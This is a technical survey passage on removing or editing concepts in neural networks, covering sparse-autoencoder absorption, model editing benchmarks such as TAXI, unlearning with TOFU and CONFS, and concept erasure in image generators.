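A direction fitted to labelled examples avoids this problem. LEACE, for example, would average over all words starting with S, including "short", and remove the resulting direction from each. Chanin and colleagues found that their probes classified first letters better than the best-matching latents of any SAE they tested. So when a concept has reliable labels, ablating a fitted direction is probably better than ablating a single latent.

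### How often absorption happens

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues took the words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the latents for that letter. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

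Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds that Google DeepMind had released for Gemma 2 and smaller sets trained for the study on Llama and Qwen models. The rate was higher in dictionaries that were wider or had fewer active latents per word, and it showed no clear pattern across layers. The measure misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent is weakly active, so the true rates are probably higher. The measure also fails after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied information about the first letter to a later position in the text.

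Karvonen and colleagues changed the measure to count partial absorption and to work at every layer. Their score is the share of the probe's direction that comes from latents other than the main ones. In the two-feature example, the score for "short" is exactly δ. However, the new score no longer measures whether the absorbing latents affect what the model does.

Allowing more latents to be active reduces absorption but makes latents less precise. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in sparser SAEs, and low precision and high recall in denser ones. The same human label can therefore be broader than the matching latent in one SAE and narrower than it in another, even when both SAEs describe the same model.

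### A dictionary built from human attributes

First letters are a simple category. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) studied a task that combines several categories. They gave GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had identified which parts of the model do this, and it suggested describing each sentence by three attributes: the recipient's name (Mary), the subject's name (John), and which of the two comes first.

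From these attributes Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary. The entry for "the recipient is Mary" is the average representation of all sentences with that recipient, minus the average over all sentences. Adding three entries to the overall average gives an approximation of any sentence's representation. To change the recipient from Mary to Anna, they subtracted one entry and added another:

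edited = original − u(recipient is Mary) + u(recipient is Anna)

They then checked whether the model predicted the same word as it did when they swapped in the representation of a sentence that really had Anna as the recipient. The two predictions agreed more than 80 per cent of the time for every attribute and part of the model tested. (For the subject's name this is weak evidence, because doing nothing often gave the same prediction.)

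The SAEs were tested in the same way, but their latents did not have to match the attributes. For each sentence, a search procedure removed and added whichever latents brought the representation closest to the target. With SAEs trained only on sentences of this type, editing up to six latents could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the recipient. Edits with the supervised dictionary had swapped one entry for another. With SAEs trained on general web text, a clear effect often required editing 32 or more latents, and some of those edits replaced nearly everything the SAE had captured.

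As a baseline, Makelov and colleagues also trained SAEs on the task sentences with directions fixed at random. At least on this task, these gave about as much control over the model as the SAEs trained on web text, which makes the web-text SAEs' result look worse.

### Occlusion and over-splitting

Two patterns in the SAEs trained on the task help explain the poor control. The first, which Makelov and colleagues call *feature occlusion*, appeared in one of the model's attention heads, a component that selects which earlier words to draw on. The head's representations contain both the subject's name and the recipient's, and removing either name changes the model's output by a similar amount. But the SAEs had a latent for almost every recipient and for few of the subjects. The number of names with a subject latent never exceeded 22 out of 216, even with a generous standard for a match (an F1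 above 0.5).

Larger dictionaries and more training data did not help the autoencoders find latents for subjects. Makelov and colleagues tried as many as 100,000 training sentences and 8,192 latents, although the supervised dictionary needed only about 500 entries. The likely cause is that the recipient entries are slightly longer than the subject entries. When they shrank the recipient part of the representations, latents for subjects appeared and latents for recipients disappeared. Someone who wanted to ablate "John is the subject" in the original model would usually find no latent to set to zero.

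The second pattern is *over-splitting*. The order of the names has only two values, yet the SAEs spread it over ten or more latents. Each latent was active on a small, mostly separate set of sentences and had no obvious meaning. Nobody could pick out the right latents by reading their labels, unlike the recognisable pieces in the "L" example. Zeroing one would remove the attribute from a seemingly arbitrary handful of sentences.

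SAEs trained with different random starts or on different sentences split the attribute in ways that were more alike than expected by chance, so over-splitting is not just noise from a particular training run. Makelov and colleagues also reproduced the effect with artificial data made of two overlapping clouds of points. At every penalty strength they tried, an SAE with 1,000 suitably scaled random latents had a lower loss than an ideal one with a single latent per cloud. More training data would not change this result.

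### Were the attributes or the SAEs at fault?

GPT-2 may not divide these sentences up as the researchers did. Makelov and colleagues describe other dictionaries that would be just as legitimate. One has an entry for the typical gender of a name plus a small correction for the individual name. Another has entries for small overlapping groups of names, so that two or three groups together identify one name. They think the dictionaries their SAEs learned are most like the second, since one latent covered 23 names and another responded to names beginning with E. They also say that over-splitting does not necessarily mean that an SAE has failed, because the two-valued attribute may not belong to the most concise description of the model.

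Still, the attributes were not arbitrary. A dictionary built from the sentences' first, second and third names approximated the model poorly, even though that description seems just as natural. The control test also did not penalize dictionaries for using other categories. A dictionary with genders and corrections could change a name by swapping two entries instead of one and would have passed easily.

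The artificial data are stronger evidence against the SAEs. The researchers chose the true features in these data, so a mismatch with human labels cannot explain why training still favoured many latents over two. A similar simulation reproduced occlusion, though the effect weakened when they accepted looser matches. The training objective alone therefore causes at least some of these failures. The supervised dictionary had an advantage, however, because the test used the attributes it was fitted to. Makelov and colleagues also studied only one task in one small model and did not tune their main SAEs exhaustively.

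The answer matters when choosing what to ablate. Better labels would help identify better latents if the attributes were wrong, but relabelling cannot isolate a feature the model uses if the SAE spread it across latents or missed it.

### Scoring the removal of a labelled concept

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. They created two of these measures to test whether a few latents hold a whole concept and nothing else. In both, they set latents to zero. They consider this a stricter test than pushing latents to extreme values, as in attempts to unlearn hazardous biology, because a strong push on a few latents can change behaviour even when the concept is spread over many.

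One measure is *spurious correlation removal*. It starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so that the classifier mixes up profession and gender. The test zeroes the latents most closely tied to gender (usually 20) and measures how well the classifier then identifies professions in a balanced set:

score = (accuracy after zeroing − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before)

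The best possible accuracy is that of a classifier trained on profession directly. If accuracy rose from 60 to 74 per cent and the best possible were 95, the score would be 14/35, or 0.4. A high score means that this classifier no longer relies on gender, but other classifiers might still detect it.

The other measure, *targeted probe perturbation*, trains a probe for each of several classes, such as dentists and architects. It zeroes the latents for one class at a time and compares the damage:

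score = average drop for the targeted class − average drop for the other classes

Under-removal makes the first term small, and over-removal makes the second large. Both lower the score, so a low score doesn't show which occurred. For example, drops of 10 and 0 points give the same score as drops of 25 and 15. Scores are also hard to compare across models. SAEs trained on a network with random weights scored higher than those trained on the finished model, which Karvonen and colleagues attributed to the random network's weaker probes.

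Karvonen and colleagues found that wider dictionaries reconstructed representations more accurately and had latents that a language model could describe better. For most designs, however, going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents made absorption worse and lowered the score for removing spurious correlations. The test zeroed 20 latents, which are a smaller share of a larger dictionary, but the decline mostly persisted when the researchers zeroed more. They suspect that splitting and absorption caused it. Someone who chooses a dictionary because its latents are easy to describe may therefore choose a worse one for ablation.

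### Dictionaries that learn hierarchies

The main exception in SAEBench was the Matryoshka SAE. Its dictionary has several nested parts, and each part has to reconstruct the representation using only its own latents. This discourages absorption. If the smallest part has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", the S latent has to be active on "short" or the reconstruction gets worse. In Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs did 30 to 40 per cent better than the other designs on absorption and spurious correlations. The advantage in removing spurious correlations did not appear in the much smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because that model represents the tested concepts less clearly.

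Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the hierarchy into the dictionary itself. They assign latents to parents, and a child can be active only when its parent is:

child's activation = child's usual activation if the parent is active, and 0 otherwise

This rule prevents a child from completely absorbing its own parent, because "short" cannot be active while "starts with S" is off. The child can still partly absorb the parent, since the parent may be only weakly active. To discourage this, training also requires each level, together with the levels above it, to reconstruct the representation as accurately as it can.

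In tests on GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs, and both had less than a standard SAE. The Matching Pursuit SAE, a third design meant to capture hierarchies, had more absorption than the standard one. Tree SAEs also had many latents that were never active, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the tree's rigid structure.

With a hierarchy of latents, people could ablate a parent and all its descendants as a unit. This could remove "starts with S" from "short" as well as from "sun", but only if the branch contains the right latents. Earlier work treated one latent as the parent of another if it was nearly always active when the other was, and Cao and colleagues show that this test is not enough. One latent was active on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". By the old test, its children included two narrower time latents and one for political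 words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". Zeroing that branch to remove references to time would also have removed references to party politics.

Their remedy is to train a probe to find the direction of the child's concept, then require both the child's and the parent's directions to point partly along it. The political latent fails this test because the time latent's direction has little in common with the political concept's. Absorption tilts a specific latent's direction towards the general one, so a high cosine similarity with a probe for the general concept can indicate that zeroing the specific latent will remove more than its label suggests.

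A related problem is that a latent may be made of smaller parts. Chanin and colleagues describe an experiment by Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024), who trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. It split a latent for "Einstein" into parts including "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Zeroing the Einstein latent would presumably remove some of each part, though only where that latent is active. Cao and colleagues found that Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had fewer composite latents than the other designs, so their latents are safer choices for zeroing.

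### Single neurons as the unit

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders largely because they believed that a network's own neurons mix unrelated concepts. Two findings from late 2026 challenge that belief. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates that about nine in ten neurons in an open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations count as separate units. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reports that neurons seldom contribute two unrelated concepts at the same time.

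If this holds widely, neurons have advantages for ablation. They are already part of the model, so nobody has to choose a dictionary size or sparsity penalty, and there is no reconstruction error. Given Cammarata's condition, however, setting a neuron to zero could remove two functions when the aim was to remove one. Suppressing only its positive or only its negative values would be safer.

A neuron with a single function may still hold only part of a concept. Dalvi and colleagues' classifier, for example, needed dozens of BERT's neurons to identify "person". If each neuron had a single function, an ablation would be less likely to damage something unrelated, but researchers would still have to work out how many neurons to switch off.

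### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are better for discovering concepts that a researcher could not have named in advance than for acting on concepts already chosen. They point out that the main negative results come from tasks that act on chosen concepts. Besides AxBench, they cite Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), who compared classifiers on 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players. Classifiers that used SAE latents did no better than those that used the model's representations directly. Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising, because an SAE only approximates the representation and so loses some of its information.

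Their examples of success are studies that did not start with a chosen concept. Movva and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to find what makes people click on news headlines. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a closely related method to study how a language model writes rhyming couplets. After a line ending in "grab it", a unit for "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line, so the model had apparently planned the rhyme.

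Peng and colleagues add that unreliable latents do less harm in discovery than in detection or steering, where every miss is an error in the final result. Once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label texts for that concept directly and stop using the latent. The new labels will cover any headlines the latent missed.

Removing a concept usually means acting on a known one, so this argument counts against zeroing latents just because their labels match the concept. Peng and colleagues acknowledge two objections. Some researchers think that the important problems, such as steering, all involve known concepts, so success at discovery is little reason to invest in SAEs. Others think the division between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones is too sharp. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) report that SAEs steer well if one selects the right latents, which fits Jørgensen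 and Hansen's results with Stack Exchange topics.

Checking an SAE's suggested concepts against new labels exposes false suggestions, but it cannot recover concepts the SAE never suggested. Occlusion causes such omissions. In the GPT-2 task, a researcher reading the latents would have wrongly concluded that the attention head hardly distinguishes one subject from another.

An SAE could help someone choose better labels for an eraser. A person who wants to erase "number" could search the SAE's dictionary for latents active on percentages, sums of money and ordinals, decide which of these belong to the concept, label examples of each, and fit LEACE to the finer classes. Absorption would then do less harm, because the labels would come from reading the texts rather than from which latent was active. Peng and colleagues do not test this combination. A test would need to compare these labels with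 ones people drew up without an SAE.

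## Editing a category and deleting facts about one person

*Model editing* changes a fact that a model has learned, for example so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Unlearning removes facts. Both use a few statements and are meant to affect everything those statements stand for, and nothing else. Researchers have tested whether this works by changing a thing's category, which should also change its properties, and by deleting some of the facts about a person to see whether the rest disappear too.

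### A pit bull becomes a cat

*TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) introduces a dataset of 41 categories in six groups: animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and musical instruments. Each category has a list of properties and four members, two familiar and two obscure. Each of the 976 edits moves a member to another category in the same group, such as reclassifying a pit bull as a cat.

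The editing method receives only the new category. Multiple-choice questions then test the model on properties. After an edit that makes a Siamese a dog, for example, the model must complete "A sound a Siamese makes is" by choosing "bark" over "chirp", "meow" or "moo". *Consistency* is the accuracy on properties that the new category has and the old one lacks, such as barking. *Invariance* is the accuracy on properties that both share, such as having four legs.

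Powell and colleagues edited Llama-2 7B, a 2023 model, in three ways. The first, fine-tuning, trains the model on the new statement. The second, ROME (rank-one model editing), rewrites one table of weights. The third changes no weights and puts "Imagine that a Siamese was a kind of dog" before the question. Nineteen people also each answered 100 questions of this kind.

| Accuracy | No edit | Fine-tuning | ROME | Prompt | People |
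|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New category | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.00 | – |
| Properties that should change | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Properties that should stay | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Random guessing would score about 0.25 on properties. The unedited model scores lower on the properties that should change because the old property is among the wrong answers. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model to name the new category almost every time, but the model still scored only at chance on the properties that category implies. ROME and the prompt did better, at about half the human score.

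The comparison is slightly unfair to the model. The participants were told in their instructions that a parrot imagined as a fish would have scales and swim, but the model got only the one-line prompt.

### Is "category" one thing inside the model?

ROME's scores of 0.78 and 0.43 count against the idea that a model stores "a pit bull is a dog" in one place and infers the barking from it, since changing that entry would then change the sound too. The training data probably also included statements that pit bulls bark, and an edit to the category may not change what the model learned from them. ROME's consistency was slightly higher for obscure members than for familiar ones (0.45 against 0.40), as one would expect if the training data contained less about them, but the difference is small.

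However, the prompt, which changes no stored facts, did barely better than ROME. Some of the shortfall may come from this model's poor reasoning about an imagined category, and that part would not be evidence about how it stores real ones.

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, used invented properties instead of stored ones. They told four models, for example, that birds are "daxable" and asked whether robins are too. The models answered correctly for 79 to 90 per cent of pairs, so they do pass properties from a category to its members. But they were also more willing to say yes when the two things were similar, with a correlation of 0.59 to 0.68 for a measure of similarity based on human judgements. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the part of the representations responsible for these answers reflected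 both category and similarity.

People do this too. Rodriguez and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Sloman in which people extended new properties from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, even though they agreed that both are birds. A pit bull reclassified as a cat still resembles a dog in every other respect, so a model that relies partly on resemblance would keep some of its dog properties, which TAXI counts as an error.

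Editing in the other direction gives a similar result. In *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) gave each of 452 categories the definition of another and tested whether the model still treated its members as belonging. With ROME, a Llama-2 model reproduced the new definitions with 92 per cent accuracy, but only about a third of the memberships changed. For a Mistral model the figures were 96 and 11 per cent. The results were about the same whether the new definition came from a related or an unrelated category, which suggests that members didn't stay just because they still fit the new definition. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) also reports that members mostly stayed in their category after ROME changed its definition. An edit can therefore change a category's name, definition, members or properties without the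 others changing to match, so someone who wants to change "the category" has to specify which of these they mean.

### What an edit changes

The arithmetic of ROME helps explain why properties lag behind. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, describe the common core of ROME and its successors. Take the last token of the subject, here "bull", at the layer where it most affects the answer. Let k be its representation there, W the table of weights that processes it, and m an output that would make the model say "cat". The editor looks for a change Δ that minimises

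‖(W + Δ)k − m‖

together with a penalty for changing what W does to other text. Nothing in this objective concerns meowing.

Without the penalty, the smallest change that reaches the target exactly is

Δ = (m − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

For any other input k′, the edit shifts the output by (m − Wk) multiplied by (k · k′)/(k · k). It therefore affects inputs with similar representations, whether or not they are logically related to the edited fact. The penalty limits this spread but does not direct it towards facts that follow logically from the edit. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes side effects on other facts about the same entity from side effects on seemingly unrelated facts with similar representations in the model. Tests organised by entity often miss the second kind.

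Liu and colleagues suspect that many edits create little more than a link between a name and a word. They edited models to say that the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux was English instead of French. The models then completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English" too. All nine editing methods failed this kind of test on all four datasets. The edited models also did much worse when asked whether the new statement was true or false. A link from "pit bull" to "cat" might alone be enough to make "meow" the most likely of four options, so ROME's 0.43 on TAXI could overstate how much of the category it changed.

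An edit can also change related knowledge that should have stayed the same. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied an editing method and an unlearning method at different levels of concept hierarchies in 13 models. In open-ended answers, editing caused these unwanted changes in 35 per cent of cases, against 15 per cent for unlearning. Unlearning more often left the old knowledge in place (35 per cent of cases, against 20 per cent for editing). GPT-4o created the hierarchies, so what counts as an unwanted change may partly reflect a difference between its categories and those of the edited model.

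### Making the consequences follow

One remedy is to also edit the facts that follow from the new one. *ChainEdit* (2025) gives the example of an edit that makes Carol the father of Alice. Ordinary methods leave Rose as Alice's mother. ChainEdit applies the rule that a person's mother is their father's spouse, asks the model who Carol's spouse is, and edits the mother too. This second edit is wrong whenever the rule is wrong, such as when the father's spouse is a stepmother. *PropMEND* (2025) instead trains a second network to adjust the update so that the model can use the new fact in answers that take several steps.

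More training text also helps. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents set in a world where a false claim was true, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The model then usually relied on the claim when writing code or making estimates, and defended it when challenged. Edits by AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME, carried over poorly to such tasks. Prompts carried over well, unlike in TAXI, but the model often abandoned the claim under pressure. The documents worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity. "A pit bull is a cat" is presumably such a claim. The documents are also generated from a detailed description of the imagined world, so a person or another model has again written in some of the consequences.

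Sutradhar and Roger (November 2026) showed in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that a model can learn to do this for facts it was never trained on. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each with the relevant fact in the prompt, and then tested it on new ones. They measured how often the model acted on a new fact without attributing it to the prompt. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 to 0.65 after training on 100 facts, and to 0.86 after 10,000. For most kinds of fact, the model also reasoned about consequences nearly as often as one fine-tuned on that single fact, though it abandoned the fact more easily when challenged. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and rates were lower on two public datasets. Still, the result suggests that the poor spread of edits in TAXI is not a fixed limit of language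 models. None of these studies tested the newer methods on TAXI's category changes.

### Deleting only some of what a model knows

A person who asks for their details to be deleted from a model cannot see which details it has learned. They will probably omit some and list others that the model never knew. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, tested both mistakes in a September 2026 study. They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, which let them decide what the model (Llama-2-7B-Chat) would learn. For each of 20 authors, they made three groups of five facts:

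- known and requested: the model learned them, and they are in the forget set;
- known but omitted: the model learned them, but the request leaves them out;
- requested but never known: they are in the forget set, but the model never saw them.

The model also learned all the facts about the other 180 authors, which it was supposed to keep.

Kim and colleagues used gradient ascent, which is ordinary training in reverse. Training adjusts the parameters θ to lower a loss L, here the negative log-probability of the correct answer. Gradient ascent takes a step of size η that raises the loss on the forget set F:

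θ′ = θ + ηg_F

The gradient g_F is the direction in which the loss on F rises fastest. For a small step, the effect on any other set of facts D is approximately

L_D(θ′) − L_D(θ) ≈ η⟨g_F, g_D⟩

The inner product ⟨g_F, g_D⟩ is large if the same changes to the parameters would raise both losses, and close to zero if the two sets depend on different parameters. Whether the facts are about the same person matters only if it affects how much their gradients overlap.

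If the forget set has equal numbers of known and never-known facts, g_F is the average of their gradients, and the damage to retained facts is

(η/2) × (⟨g_known, g_retain⟩ + ⟨g_never, g_retain⟩)

An invented model has two parameters and is updated with a step size of 0.1. The gradient is (2, 1) for known and requested facts, (0, 1) for omitted facts and for retained facts, and (0, 3) for never-known facts. Adding the never-known facts changes g_F from (2, 1) to (1, 2).

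| Rise in loss | Only known facts requested | Never-known facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Known but omitted | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Retained | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The omitted facts are damaged exactly as much as the retained ones, because they have no more in common with the requested facts than the retained ones do. The facts the model never knew double the damage elsewhere and slightly weaken the intended forgetting.

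The real model behaved much the same way, except that the intended forgetting did not weaken. The next table gives its results after 60 steps. ROUGE-L measures how much of the reference answer the model reproduces in the right order. A model that doesn't know a fact can still give an answer that shares some words with the reference, so a score of 0.42 does not mean that the model retained 42 per cent of the facts.

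| | Before | Only known facts requested | Never-known facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and requested: ROUGE-L | 0.990 | 0.424 | 0.402 |
| Known but omitted: ROUGE-L | 0.986 | 0.631 | 0.609 |
| Retained: ROUGE-L | 0.991 | 0.640 | 0.609 |
| Known and requested: probability | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known but omitted: probability | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Retained: probability | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

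Omitted facts about the 20 authors fell to 0.63, and facts about unrelated authors fell to 0.64, so nearly all of the decline in the omitted facts came from general damage to the model rather than from forgetting their author. Given five examples, gradient ascent could not remove everything about an author as a unit. However, the model had learned these authors from separate questions and answers. Facts about a real person, who appears in many connected texts, may be more closely linked.

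Adding facts the model never knew cut the probability of retained answers from 0.658 to 0.412, while that of the requested answers barely changed. At step 48 of this second run, the requested answers still had a probability of 0.350, higher than at the end of the first run, but the retained answers had already dropped to 0.435, so further deletion alone does not explain the harm. Kim and colleagues found that the gradient for never-known facts overlapped far more with the gradient for retained facts than the gradient for known facts did. Their explanation is that the update has no specific memory to act on, so it disturbs the model broadly. The ROUGE-L score for retained answers fell much less, from 0.640 to 0.609, which suggests that the model often gave similar answers with less confidence.

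### Asking the model what it knows

Kim and colleagues propose building the forget set from the model's own answers. Their method, CONFS (short for "confession-to-forget-set"), has five steps:

1. Give the model only the person's name and ask for everything it remembers, five times over.
2. Have GPT-4o split the answers into single facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object.
3. Ask the model for further details where a fact suggests them, such as the publication year of a book it has named.
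4. Have GPT-4o turn each fact into a question and answer.
5. Ask the model each question five times and discard the fact if its answers tend to contradict it.

Step 5 removes many of the facts that the model made up on the spot. It deliberately keeps errors that the model makes consistently, because the model would repeat those to users too.

CONFS produced 300 questions about the 20 authors. The questions matched 38 per cent of the 400 original facts, and 43 per cent of the questions matched an original fact. Both figures are low estimates, because a match required one question to cover a whole original answer, and many of those answers contain several facts. In more than half of the misses, CONFS had found at least part of the answer. Simply asking a model for questions and answers about the authors matched 18 per cent of the original facts. A method from RWKU, a benchmark on real people,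 matched 16 per cent despite generating 4,000 questions.

The next table shows ROUGE-L after gradient ascent with each forget set. Before unlearning, both scores were 0.98.

| Forget set | Authors to forget (lower is better) | Other authors (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original facts | 0.542 | 0.566 |
| CONFS | 0.374 | 0.847 |
| RWKU method | 0.592 | 0.380 |
| Simple request | 0.837 | 0.784 |

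CONFS did better here than the original facts, perhaps because its short, single-fact questions do less damage than full sentences. Even a perfect match to the original facts would only have equalled their result. The original facts still produced more forgetting when measured by the probability of the correct answer (0.303, against 0.372 for CONFS). With a method that trains the model to say it does not know, every forget set made the model refuse almost all questions, including those about other authors, so a well-chosen forget set does not make up for a poor unlearning method.

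The advantage also nearly disappeared for real people. On ten public figures, gradient ascent reduced question-answering scores from 0.521 to 0.060 with CONFS and to 0.065 with the benchmark's own forget set. Knowledge of related topics declined about equally in both cases.

CONFS can target only facts that the model outputs when prompted in this way, so facts that emerge under other prompts may remain. Kim and colleagues limit it to facts about entities and say that long narratives or procedures would need a different approach. For a privacy request, sending the person's details to another company's model for sorting is also awkward. Open-weight models could sort them on the developer's own computers, and in the tests they did this almost as well as GPT-4o.

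### Two meanings of a deletion request

Whether the surviving facts in the TOFU experiment are a failure depends on what the person wanted. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) argues that researchers use the word "unlearning" for two different goals. Let A(D) be the model trained on data D, let S be the forget set, and let S_full be all the training examples of the concept or behaviour that S represents.

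- *Untraining* aims for A(D without S), a model that never saw these particular examples.
- *Unlearning*, in their narrower sense, aims for A(D without S_full), a model that never saw any example of the concept.

They illustrate this with a dataset of shapes and a forget set of two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still recognises the two circles, because it can learn from the other circles in the data. It no longer recognises the star, because few other stars remain. After unlearning, it recognises no circles or stars.

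The difference is greatest for examples that the model has not memorised. Triantafillou and colleagues use a standard score for this:

memorisation of x = P(correct on x, trained with x) − P(correct on x, trained without x)

If this is near zero for every example in S, and S has little influence on other examples, untraining requires no change to the model, but unlearning may require a large one.

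Triantafillou and colleagues class privacy requests as untraining and the removal of dangerous knowledge as unlearning. But someone who lists five facts about themselves could mean either "undo the use of these records" or "keep nothing about me". On the first reading, the model in Kim and colleagues' experiment correctly kept the omitted facts, and it should have ignored the facts it had never learned, since there was nothing to undo. On the second, every omitted fact the model kept was a leak. Even perfect untraining on a person's own records could leave the model with whatever it learned about them from news reports.

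The forget set alone cannot determine which reading is right because, as Triantafillou and colleagues point out, a partial set of examples can fit more than one behaviour. For example, five facts about Jaime Vasquez, a fictional true-crime writer from Santiago in TOFU, could represent everything about him, his private life, or Chilean crime writing.

The two goals also need different tests. A *membership inference attack* is an attempt to determine whether a given example was in the training data. If it fails on the forget set, that is evidence of successful untraining, but the model may still have learned the concept from other examples. Methods designed for one goal can also fail at the other. Triantafillou and colleagues cite Goel and colleagues (2024), who found that some methods could remove corrupted data when the forget set contained all of it but failed badly when the set contained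 only part of it.

Researchers already distinguish "data unlearning" from "concept unlearning", but Triantafillou and colleagues argue that both start from a set of examples, and that the terms leave it unclear whether they describe the method or the result. Their definition of unlearning works only if someone can say which training examples belong to S_full. For a named person, those examples are roughly the texts that mention the person. For a hazardous subject, people first have to agree on what the subject includes. For a general ability such as detecting edges in images, there may be no natural set of examples to leave out.

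## Erasing object categories from image generators

Most people agree on what counts as a cat, so everyday objects are a simpler test of erasure than information about someone's private life or a hazardous subject. Mistakes are also easy to see in pictures. After a developer erases "cat" from an image generator, anyone can ask it for kittens, tigers and houses and look at the images.

### Retraining a model's response to a word

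Image generators such as Stable Diffusion, first released in 2022, start from random noise and remove it in steps. At each step, a network predicts the noise in the current picture. The prediction depends on a numerical encoding of the prompt, so the same starting noise can become a picture of a cat or a house.

Many erasure methods retrain the network to respond to "cat" as it used to respond to some other prompt, often an empty one. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write the common objective as

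‖ε′(cat) − ε(replacement)‖² + ‖ε′(neutral) − ε(neutral)‖²

Here ε is the original network's noise prediction for a prompt, and ε′ is the retrained network's. Minimising the left-hand term breaks the link between the word and its pictures, while minimising the right-hand term preserves the response to a neutral prompt. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), a widely used method, fine-tunes the network to steer its output away from the concept.

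Neither term includes kittens or tigers. The effect on images of them depends on how much the network's processing of those words overlaps with its processing of "cat", much as ROME's side effects depended on which inputs had similar representations.

### What disappears along with "cat"

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) built EraseBench, a benchmark of over 100 concepts, to measure this overlap. For each target, they asked a language model for "paraphrases", which the erasure should also remove, and for similar concepts, which it should leave alone. They generated more than 100 images per concept with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to judge whether each image showed what the prompt named. The table gives the share of images that did, before and after three methods erased "cat".

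| Prompt | Should it go? | Before | ESD | AdvUnlearn | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Yes | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Kitten | Yes | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| Tabby | Yes | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| British Shorthair | Yes | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Lynx | No | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Tiger | No | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| Panther | No | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
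| House | No | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The survival of kittens, tabbies and British Shorthairs is under-removal, since all of them are cats. After ESD, prompts for a British Shorthair still produce one about half the time. The loss of panthers and lynxes is over-removal. Receler removed nearly all the cats, but also most of the tigers. A developer who tested only "cat" and "house" would see neither problem.

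The cat results are fairly typical. Averaged over ten animals, ESD reduced the recognition rate from 86.5 to 24.5 per cent for targets, from 90.2 to 50.5 per cent for their paraphrases, and from 85.0 to 65.9 per cent for similar animals.

These figures depend on the benchmark's categories. For "bear", EraseBench lists polar bears as a paraphrase but pandas only as similar. If erasing "bear" also removed pandas, the benchmark would count that as damage, even though pandas are bears and a zoologist would consider the erasure successful. CLIP's classifications are also rough. The unedited model scored 0.98 on "Nubian goat" but only 0.37 on "goat", probably because the names CLIP was choosing between overlap.

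### Resemblance or wording?

ESD seems to have acted mainly on the word "cat" and on words with similar encodings. If it had removed the appearance of cats, the model would also have stopped generating British Shorthairs, which look like cats. AdvUnlearn left most kittens and removed most tabbies, while ESD removed slightly more kittens than tabbies. Appearance alone cannot explain this difference, because kittens look equally like cats in both experiments.

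EraseBench's tests on painters support the same conclusion. For each of 15 artists, Amara and colleagues wrote prompts that described the style without naming the artist, such as swirling brushstrokes and vibrant, unblended colours for Van Gogh. Erasing the artists' names with ESD reduced CLIP's accuracy less on these descriptions (from 80.7 to 61.9 per cent) than on similar, untargeted artists (from 69.0 to 40.3 per cent).

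Erasing "lock" reduced the proportion of recognisable keys from 0.98 to 0.59. Keys and locks often appear together in text and pictures, though they don't look much alike.

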